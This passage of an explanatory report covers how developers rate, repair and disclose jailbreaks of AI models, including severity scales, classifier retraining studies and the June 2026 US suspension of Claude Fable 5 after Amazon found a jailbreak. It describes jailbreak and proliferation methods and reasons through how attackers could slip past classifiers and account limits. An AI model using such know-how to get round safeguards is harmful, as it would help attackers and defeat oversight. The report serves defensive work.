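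Now that GLM-5.3 is available, a jailbreak that gets Claude to build similar exploits helps attackers less than it would have in the spring. Its rating should drop on both cyber scales, even though Claude is no safer and attackers have more help now. A low rating can therefore mean that fixing one model would achieve little, even if the danger is high.

### Who chooses the comparison and who does the scoring

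A jailbreak's severity rating can depend entirely on which existing tools its output is compared with. The same answer may be a large gain over a search engine, a small gain over a freely available model and no gain over a rival's jailbroken model. Anthropic includes weaker AI models in the comparison. In the Fable 5 dispute, it reported that several of these models could reproduce the behaviour that had alarmed the government.

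Suppose one jailbreak works on four companies' models. Each company could point to the other three, say that attackers already have this capability, and score its own problem as zero. All four would then have a reason to leave it unfixed. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that an attacker refused by one model can go to another, which is a reason for all four to fix their models. An assessor could avoid the circularity by excluding any model that the same method unlocks from the comparison. Neither Anthropic's examples nor the Forum's traffic-flooding example covers this case.

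Developers also have a conflict of interest because they usually rate the jailbreaks of their own models, and a high rating can bring them government attention, urgent work and bad publicity. Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and set repair dates on their own. He would benefit if outside testers had more influence, but developers have at least as strong an interest in low ratings.

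Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale owned by the companies it is used to grade will have trouble earning trust. The Frontier Model Forum only partly solves this, because its members are the leading developers. The essay favours an established standards group such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. That system had reached version 0.8 and covers many kinds of AI flaw besides jailbreaks. The essay's author discloses being a founding member of it. Its other founding members include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and people from US government agencies, so the developers would still have some say, though less than in the Forum.

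Developers can't leave the scoring entirely to outsiders, because only developers have the usage records, the confidential test questions and a copy of the model without safeguards. As a workable compromise, the developer could score each jailbreak first, and an outside assessor could rescore a sample from the same evidence. If their scores often differed by more than one level, either the developer would be biased or the definitions of the levels would be too vague, and the ratings would need to be improved before a government relied on them.

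### Whether it makes sense to add the points

Adding the scores looks crude, but there is a mathematical case for it. Suppose the danger of a jailbreak is the product of four quantities: how much it helps with each attack, how many kinds of attack it works on, how easy it is to use and how many people can obtain it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d

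If each point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same factor, the sum of the points is a logarithm of the total danger. Each level would then be several times worse than the last, as Anthropic intends. This is presumably what the company means by calling its scale "logarithmic in spirit".

The assumption that a point is worth the same on every axis is weak. Under the Forum's ratings, a well-known trick that gives attackers a slight advantage could score 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other axes, a total of 10. A jailbreak that unlocks the model's full ability across several kinds of attack, but only for a few experts with a lot of money, could score 3 for capability gain, 3 for scope and 0 on the other axes, a total of 6. If each point triples the danger, the well-known trick is 81 times as dangerous as the second jailbreak, which is hard to believe.

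The Forum's ceiling should limit overrating in cases like the first, because a low capability gain caps the final grade. Anthropic's staff could raise the second jailbreak's level by hand, but they could not lower the first's. Anthropic also needs its special rule for zero gain because it adds the scores, so a jailbreak that provides no capability gain could still score points for being broad, easy and well known. If the scores were multiplied, a zero for capability gain would make the total zero.

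Experience with CVSS also suggests that a severity score isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. This is the main complaint in an essay from Resilient Cyber, which cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. Security teams now supplement CVSS with a separate system that estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. According to the essay, the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a decision process that considers more of the circumstances.

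The jailbreak scales have the same gap. Discoverability measures how easily people could get a method, but none of the three scales has a score for whether anyone has used it. A developer can partly fill the gap by searching its own logs, which most software makers can't do once they have shipped a product. It would be better to report this evidence beside the rating than to add it as another score, because a log search can miss people who used the method.

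A jailbreak's severity also depends on how the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbroken customer service chatbot with a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems. The same method could do far more damage in the second case.

### The gap for biology

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's cover only cyber attacks, and no organisation appears to have published an equivalent for individual biological jailbreaks. Public measures that include biology mostly rate whole models. FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how much it costs to find a working attack. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), the security company behind the jailbreaking contest described earlier, launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of models' chemical and biological capabilities. Neither would help an employee decide which of two reports to handle first.

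The closest thing to a severity rating is the high-risk threshold that Cunningham and colleagues set for their confidential questions. It covers the jailbreak's breadth and the quality of the answers, but not what attackers could find elsewhere or how easily they could get the method.

A developer could borrow the four cyber axes to rate biological jailbreaks, and breadth would transfer well. Anthropic scores breadth because a broader method is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack, which is also why the company worries about universal jailbreaks in biology. Capability gain would transfer badly because the cyber scale gives high scores to output that helps experts and gives less weight to help for novices. A developer that copied this definition could give a low score to a biological jailbreak that seriously helped novices, which is the main concern behind ASL-3. A biological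 scale would need to score the gain for novices and experts separately, then use the higher score.

The moving baseline is also harder to defend in biology, where there may be no equivalent of the Log4Shell patch. If dangerous biological information became widely available, a jailbreak that revealed it would add no capability, but only because the harm had already spread.

Anthropic could explain its cyber scale with a famous software flaw because the details no longer help attackers much. A realistic biological example would have to reveal which information is hard to find, and that is an information hazard. The comparison list for a biological scale would probably have to stay confidential, which would make it harder for outsiders to check the scores.

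### What a biological score could rest on

To score capability gain in biology, an assessor needs evidence of how much a model without safeguards helps people do something dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 trial measured written plans, which are very different from laboratory work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

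Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, which is too few to establish that the models gave novices no useful advantage. By a rough calculation, the 95% range for the effect of AI runs from cutting the success rate by nearly four fifths to almost tripling it. The trial shows that most novices fail at this work with or without AI, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit for the few who succeed.

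The trial also used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. An assessor could use the trial as evidence about a jailbreak of one of those older models, but using it to give a jailbreak of Fable 5 a capability gain of zero would be a mistake.

Anthropic considers its newer models more dangerous. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports the company's view that models of this class can give guidance on biological research beyond what conventional online sources usually offer, which could help malicious users. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the same month, concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Fable 5 uses the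 same underlying model, so a jailbreak that defeated all its biological safeguards might provide similar help.

The system card's conclusion doesn't contradict the trial, because the trial tested novices with older models and the conclusion concerns capable attackers with a newer one. The trial is better evidence in one respect, because it measured what people did in a laboratory. Anthropic's conclusion is a company's judgement of its own product, and outsiders can't check all the evidence behind it. The thresholds for these judgements can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so anyone comparing judgements from before and after the update should check which threshold applied.

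With so little information, a developer would have to score many biological jailbreaks by judgement. In the invented forum case, discoverability gets the full score because the method is public. Breadth is limited because the posted prompt produced only two detailed, accurate answers. Capability gain is low for a novice, who can't tell the accurate answers from the inaccurate ones, but it may be higher for someone with training.

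To settle that last point, a specialist could try to find the same information without the jailbreak, using ordinary search tools and models anyone can download. Suppose one answer turns up within an hour and the other takes a week to piece together from research papers. The jailbreak then saves a trained person some time, so its capability gain is above zero, but it doesn't give them anything they couldn't have worked out. A fair rating would be low or medium. The developer should still prioritize this jailbreak over a confidential one with the same rating, because the developer found in its logs that people had already used it, including one person it can't identify.

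## Repairing the safeguard and testing the repair

Once the developer has rated the forum jailbreak of 3 March, it can start on a repair. It has the posted prompt, the adapted version its staff tester wrote and a list of accounts that used the method. Repairs can take anywhere from minutes to weeks, so it makes sense to begin with the quick ones and replace them as better ones become ready.

### From suspending accounts to retraining the model

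The developer can suspend or restrict the accounts that used the method to ask about biology. This stops those users at once, but it doesn't prevent other people who read the post from using the method. It also takes an investigator's time and risks punishing an honest user.

Blocking the exact text of the prompt is almost as fast. The check takes very little compute and rarely affects innocent users, because hardly anyone types a long jailbreak by accident. Someone who changes a few words will get past it, but many people who copy a prompt from a forum will paste it unchanged.

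A blunter option is to widen the existing classifier's safety margin. Anthropic can do this without new training data, but the classifier will then refuse more ordinary requests. An early prototype that Sharma and colleagues tuned for maximum protection refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A developer might tolerate a smaller increase in refusals for a weekend.

Retraining the classifier on many variants of the reported jailbreak takes longer, usually a day to several weeks, but it can block wordings that nobody has posted yet.

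Retraining the model itself is the slowest option. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptiveGuard* that it takes a lot of computing and can make a model less creative. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) proposes automating it by storing each detected jailbreak with a refusal and training the model on these pairs. But when Sharma and colleagues trained a model on successful attacks, the training did not generalize reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code, which was one reason they turned to classifiers. Most developers would do better to save retraining for the next version of the model.

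For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock.

### How much a single example is worth

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that best shows the value of one report. In *Rapid Response*, they measured how well a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example from it. They chose this approach over trying to build a model that resists everything because people had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release.

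Their benchmark used six published jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o and two smaller models, Llama 3 and Mistral. A separate classifier screened the requests to each model. For every strategy, the researchers prepared one set of attacks for the defence to learn from and a second set of the same kind to test it. A third set used an altered version of the strategy, to imitate attackers who adapt. Each set covered 100 harmful requests that did not appear in the others.

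In the important step, which the researchers call "jailbreak proliferation", they gave a language model a successful jailbreak and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write a new prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. They did this 1,000 times per strategy and made the results, along with ordinary requests, available to five kinds of defence.

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, so about one in 250 of the attacks that used to work still got through. When the attacker changed the strategy, the reduction was 93.6%, and about one in 16 got through. Filters that looked for patterns in the text reduced the success rate of the original attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect when the attacks changed. A filter for the exact text would presumably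 do even worse.

Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on repeated copies of the single example, 12% of attacks across both test sets succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. The researchers used altered attacks chosen in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the repaired system and keep trying. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows how the repair works might design attacks to evade it. Wrongly refused requests barely increased, but the researchers measured this with conversations from a collection also used to train the classifier. The harmful requests were also general, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for biology.

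Peng and colleagues also warn against relying on rapid repair alone where one harmful answer could do great damage. Rapid repair works best when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to step in. Anthropic expects this to be the case in biology.

### Faster repairs since 2024

Later work confirms that a classifier becomes a poor defence if nobody updates it. Yang and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, on 100 harmful requests in plain language, and it blocked 72. When they disguised the same requests with each of three known kinds of jailbreak, it blocked 50, 20 and 12. Their own system looks for requests that are unlike its training data and updates itself on what it finds.

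*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of repairs to a product in use, a classifier sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. When staff confirm a new threat, they give the system a description of it and at least 30 examples. The system generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, discards the faulty ones and retrains the classifier. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process.

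Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training material, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language too. These are the company's own figures. The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, and Cisco's testers got their biological answers over as many as five turns, so a developer couldn't rely on this kind of repair to stop attacks like theirs.

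Harmless examples in the training data help keep a classifier from blocking legitimate requests. Before one of the repairs, Sangfor's classifier had learned to treat role-play as a sign of harm, and it blocked 67% of harmless requests written that way. Afterwards it blocked under 2% of them and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones. A developer repairing a biological jailbreak could likewise train on harmless biology questions written in the style of the jailbreak, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the style or the subject.

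Ming and colleagues also found that automatic detection can fail. When they tested AdaptiveGuard on new kinds of harmful content in ordinary language, it did not flag the content as unusual and never updated itself. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead checks requests and answers against stores of knowledge about attacks. Ming and colleagues object that systems relying on stored attacks must encounter an attack before they can store it, and that they handle variants poorly. A report from someone who has seen an attack on a forum helps both kinds of system by identifying an attack they have missed or not yet encountered.

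Sangfor still requires a person to confirm each threat, partly so that nobody can corrupt the training data. This is a sensible precaution for any developer with a public reporting form, because someone could submit ordinary biology questions labelled as jailbreaks, and an automatic system would learn to block them.

Sangfor's process uses models from three other developers to write the training examples. This would be unsafe for a biological jailbreak because it would mean sending the method and dangerous questions to other companies. The developer making the repair should write the examples with an internal model and keep them in the same restricted store as the report.

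### Turning written rules into a classifier

A repair built from one report covers one family of jailbreaks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to cover a whole subject, using a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and prohibits help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

A model without safeguards writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Software then translates, rewords and disguises them with known jailbreaks, and another process generates new attacks. Sharma and colleagues add ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers on the mixture, one for requests and one for answers. The answer classifier scores an answer while the model is still writing it and can cut it off.

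The developer can add a reported jailbreak to this process as another disguise. It can then be applied to every prohibited category, including ones the reporter never tried, and to the permitted categories.

In an automated test on chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts on its own and 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, so the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

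In the 2026 successor from Cunningham and colleagues, a single classifier now judges each answer together with the request that produced it, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. To save money, the new design also uses a "probe" that checks all traffic first and passes only about 5.5% of it to the full classifier. The probe is a simple formula that uses numbers the model has already computed while writing, so it costs almost nothing to run.

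| System | Computing cost (previous design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Answers judged with their requests | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Same, with a cheaper first check | 28 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The most certain improvement is that the final system uses less compute than the previous design. It adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model, if the previous design added about as much as Sharma and colleagues measured.

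The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. Because that is a single event, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the previous design's measured rate. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty found some universal jailbreaks in the version whose first check uses less compute, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

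The refusal rates also include both correct and mistaken refusals. A rate of 0.05% means that one request in 2,000 was refused, but it doesn't show how many of the refused requests were legitimate.

### Testing the repair

For the forum jailbreak, the developer should first repeat its original test, with the same ten questions and five attempts at each. It should use both the posted prompt and the staff tester's adapted version, because the adapted one got more answers. If either still produces a detailed, accurate answer, the repair has failed. Passing is only weak evidence that the repair works, because the developer has just trained the classifier on hundreds of similar prompts.

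New variants are a harder test, and someone who hasn't seen the training data should write them. Ming and colleagues tested Sangfor's classifier on real customer traffic kept out of training and on attacks that other researchers published. On the published attacks, it scored between 92 and 97 on F1, which is out of 100 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

A repair can also weaken protection against earlier threats. Sangfor releases an update automatically only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and no earlier threat has lost more than five points since the previous version. Five points is a large loss for a biological threat, and small losses could add up over several releases, though in practice the score for the first threat Sangfor repaired fell only from 96.7 to 96.2 after five more updates. Each update retrains the classifier from scratch on all the accumulated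 data, so the company can discard a bad update and return to the last good version.

Next, the developer needs to check a large sample of ordinary requests. If the classifier normally refuses 0.05% of traffic, 5,000 conversations will include two or three refusals, too few to show whether the rate had doubled. In 100,000 conversations, doubling would mean about 100 refusals instead of 50. Cunningham and colleagues got a large enough sample by running their final system for a month in "shadow" mode, in which the classifier judges live traffic but doesn't block anything.

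Even a large general sample can hide the damage to one group. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a professional biologist and the repair blocks all of those requests. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the biologists can no longer use the model. The developer needs a separate test with harmless biology questions to detect this. A developer may still decide to accept some wrong refusals, as Anthropic did with its new cyber classifier for Fable 5. The classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of attempts, but it also flags routine coding work more often.

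After release, the developer should keep the jailbreak in a permanent test set and run it again whenever the model or the classifier changes. It should also monitor the forum where the prompt appeared, because the people who were using the old version are the most likely to try rewording it.

### Why blocking 99% of attempts isn't enough

Suppose the repaired classifier has a 99% chance of blocking each attempt to get a given biological question answered, independent of the other attempts. The chance of at least one answer in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

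| Attempts | Chance of at least one answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 300 | 95% |

An attacker who needs answers to 30 questions should expect to make about 3,000 attempts. At one attempt a minute, that would take 50 hours, but a script could do it much faster.

Now suppose the developer leaves the classifier unchanged but suspends any account after five blocked attempts. The average account gets 5 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.05 answers, before it is suspended, so the attacker needs around 600 accounts. Opening that many is expensive if each one requires a phone number or a payment card, and hundreds of new accounts sending similar prompts are easier to notice than one.

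This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which may make the safeguard look stronger than it is. The 99% could instead mean that 99 of every 100 wordings always fail and the other one always works. The attacker would find the working one after about 100 attempts and 20 accounts, then ask all 30 questions without being blocked again. Counting blocks would never catch that last account. The developer would also need slower monitoring of finished conversations to find harmful answers the classifier let through.

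The five-block rule would also be hard on legitimate users. If the classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking each request, a biologist who sends 1,000 requests a month has about a 97% chance of reaching five blocks within the month. A fairer rule would trigger a human review after five blocks, or count only blocked requests that resemble a known jailbreak.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues' testers needed about 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk jailbreak in the final system. If every failed attempt had counted as a block, they would have lost about 40,000 accounts under the five-block rule. A strong classifier and account monitoring therefore protect a model far better together than either does alone.

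### Where a repair can't reach

All of this depends on the developer controlling the model. The developer of an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, loses that control at release. It can't update the copies, see what people ask them or suspend anyone. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the classifier protected Llama and Mistral because the researchers had placed it in front of them. Someone running their own copy can leave the classifier out, or retrain the model to stop refusing.

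The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but attackers have good reason to keep the old one. A jailbreak report is still useful to companies that host the model online, because they can add their own classifier, and it can also improve the next release. For copies already downloaded, the only dependable protection is whatever the developer did beforehand, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to "unlearn" it. Sharma and colleagues note that unlearning often fails to remove the knowledge completely and that filtering the training data is inflexible. The developer also can't go back and filter out material it overlooked.

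Old versions still on sale are a smaller problem, because the developer can repair them if it remembers to. Five older Claude models were among those that matched the jailbroken Fable 5's exploit demonstration. If the output had been a dangerous biological answer, repairing only the newest model would have left that answer available from the same company.

Each older model needs its own test and possibly its own repair. Cunningham and colleagues' probe, for example, uses the internal numbers of one particular model, so a developer would have to train another probe for each version it sells. In the forum case, the developer moved an account it couldn't identify to an older model, but this doesn't restrict the account if the jailbreak works there too. If an old version is too expensive to repair, the developer can withdraw it, but this would break customers' products that depend on it.

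The new classifier automatically protects other firms' products if they send their requests through the developer's own servers. If a cloud company hosts the model, the repair has to be installed there as well. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July 2026, it started with its own services and promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

Account monitoring works badly in both cases because thousands of people may share one business account. Five blocked attempts could come from five different customers of a tutoring app, and suspending the account would cut off the whole app. The developer needs the business either to attach a separate code to each user's requests or to watch for repeated attempts itself.

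## Telling other developers and governments

A jailbreak may still work on other companies' models after one developer has fixed its own. If that developer doesn't tell its rivals, they stay exposed until they discover the method themselves, and an attacker it has blocked can switch to one of their models. But every organisation it tells could leak the method.

Suppose each recipient of a confidential jailbreak has a 2% chance of leaking it, independent of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six recipients and about 45% with 30. A developer that knows of an unpublished jailbreak therefore has good reason to tell only organisations that can act on it.

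A jailbreak found on social media is already public, so the developer in the invented case could send every other developer a link to the forum post of 3 March on the day it confirms the problem. The version adapted by its staff tester needs more care, because it gets more answers than the posted prompt and nobody outside the company has it. The developer could offer that version to companies that have a secure place to keep it. It doesn't need to share the dangerous answers with anyone, because each company can test its own model with its own questions.

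Governments can investigate people who used a jailbreak and may know about threats that a company doesn't, though they can't repair the model. They can also force a model off the market, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### What the leading developers share with one another

The main formal route for sharing information between companies is an agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that later published a rating framework for jailbreaks. The Forum announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Sharing is voluntary, and the members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what the agreement should cover.

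The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about flaws in models, with jailbreaks as the leading example; threats, such as people trying to break into a developer's systems; and dangerous capabilities, including those relevant to biological weapons.

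A company that receives a jailbreak this way may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing its own models, improving its safeguards or preparing for incidents. The list doesn't include advertising that a competitor's model failed. It also doesn't mention passing the information to a government, so a recipient might have to ask the company that supplied it before doing so.

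It is hard to tell how well the agreement works. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks, and in May the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements". It hasn't published how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them or how many fixes followed. That summer FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro, a member's model, mostly with techniques already public, which gives some reason to doubt that the agreement is working well.

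The pilot does not include SpaceXAI (whose Grok 4.5 did worst in those tests), Zhipu AI (the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3), or any of the smaller companies that host other people's models. The Forum planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, and was still exploring how to share with governments. Meanwhile, a member that wants to warn an outsider has to arrange it separately. That is difficult because competitors who exchange information have to stay within antitrust law, and the Forum built its legal arrangements partly to ensure that its members do.

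The Forum also warned in May that companies will share less if they think the information could bring them regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Events in June gave companies reason for this concern.

### How the US government came to shut down Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

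The government knew about the release in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had warned officials of the date several times and heard no objection. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before the launch. But Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

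That week, researchers at Amazon found a way to rephrase security requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws it should have declined to look for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, hosts its models and also develops its own. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), it isn't clear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Amazon told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure requires.

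The report then reached the government on Thursday 11 June, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did so the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. The Irish Times dates Jassy's talks with officials to Friday. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios.

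Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Washington time, and was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and no further details. Neither side has published a record of the calls.

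At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government permission before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order covered foreign customers inside the country and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Violating it could bring criminal penalties.

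Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended everyone's access to Fable 5. Willison ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m. (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison, 2026).

### The arguments for and against the order

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's fullest public defence the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating a consumer product from a cyberweapon. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the government then acted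 "reluctantly" and would lift the order as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

Sacks also thought Anthropic had little standing to complain, because it had described Mythos as dangerous and asked for regulation. *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026) reproduces his view that the company had to patch any vulnerability, "big or small". Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access instead of dismissing it.

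Officials told Axios that they had singled out one company because no other model reached the level of Mythos, so none posed the same threat. This is reasonable up to a point, since a jailbreak can enable more harm on a very capable model than on a weak one.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that Friday, that the jailbreak had released very little. It described the flaws shown in the demonstration as minor and previously known, and reported that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow method, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a legal process that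 is open, fair and based on technical facts.

The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds it ironic that Anthropic, after months of warning about its own model, now argues that older ones could do the same. The argument is awkward publicity, but it doesn't contradict the warnings, because a model can be exceptionally dangerous even if a given jailbreak unlocks only its ordinary capabilities.

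Anthropic sent Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code they had planted flaws in. Turning the model's answers into working test scripts took several manual steps. She considered this ordinary defensive work and the most valuable thing such a model can do for security, and she predicted that any attempt to block it would make the model worse for defenders. Moussouris has strong credentials and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen the paper, so nobody independent could check her reading.

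Other critics objected to the use of export controls. Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the *Financial Times* (in a report carried by *The Irish Times*) that the controls would keep allied governments from using the models for defence just when they needed to. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The powers behind it were not designed for models that people use over the internet, and US courts have sometimes treated published code as protected speech.

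The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users they had already approved. Anthropic was meanwhile suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier quarrels, but Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, linked them when he posted that every day proved he had been right to throw the company out.

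### Eighteen days of talks and a new classifier

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June. The talks ended on Tuesday with the order still in force. By Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

Anthropic spent part of this time testing Amazon's examples on other models. It found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models Anthropic tried on the single exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models.

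This comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the jailbreak could have done with harder targets. If the flaws were as simple as Moussouris and Anthropic describe, strong and weak models would both find them, so the comparison couldn't show whether the jailbreak gave access to Fable 5's more unusual abilities. Testing that would have required trying the jailbreak on flaws that only Mythos could find. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed no such abilities, but it hasn't published such a test.

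Anthropic thought the behaviour harmless, but trained a new classifier with the government's help to block it. The classifier blocks over 99% of attempts at the reported technique, but also interrupts more routine coding. Moussouris was wrong that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but right that a fix would hinder defenders. Anthropic hasn't reported how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, so it is hard to judge whether blocking the technique justifies the extra interruptions.

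On Friday 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. *Fable's return and fallout* quotes a letter from that day in which Lutnick credited the negotiations with "significant progress". Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back before the public one, but only for users the government had approved.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

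The effects went beyond Anthropic. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

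### What an agreed procedure could have changed

Amazon behaved much as a responsible finder should, but its report reached the Treasury Secretary through an unrelated phone call. With a procedure in place, Amazon would have sent the same written report to Anthropic and to a named government office with technical staff. Anthropic would then have known what officials were worried about, instead of having to guess which document was behind the order.

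The office could also have asked for a comparison with other models before anyone decided on a penalty. The comparison need not have taken long, since Anthropic already had a first result by that Friday night. The flaws were already public, so allowing a fixed two or three days for checking, with close monitoring of the model, would have been a modest risk.

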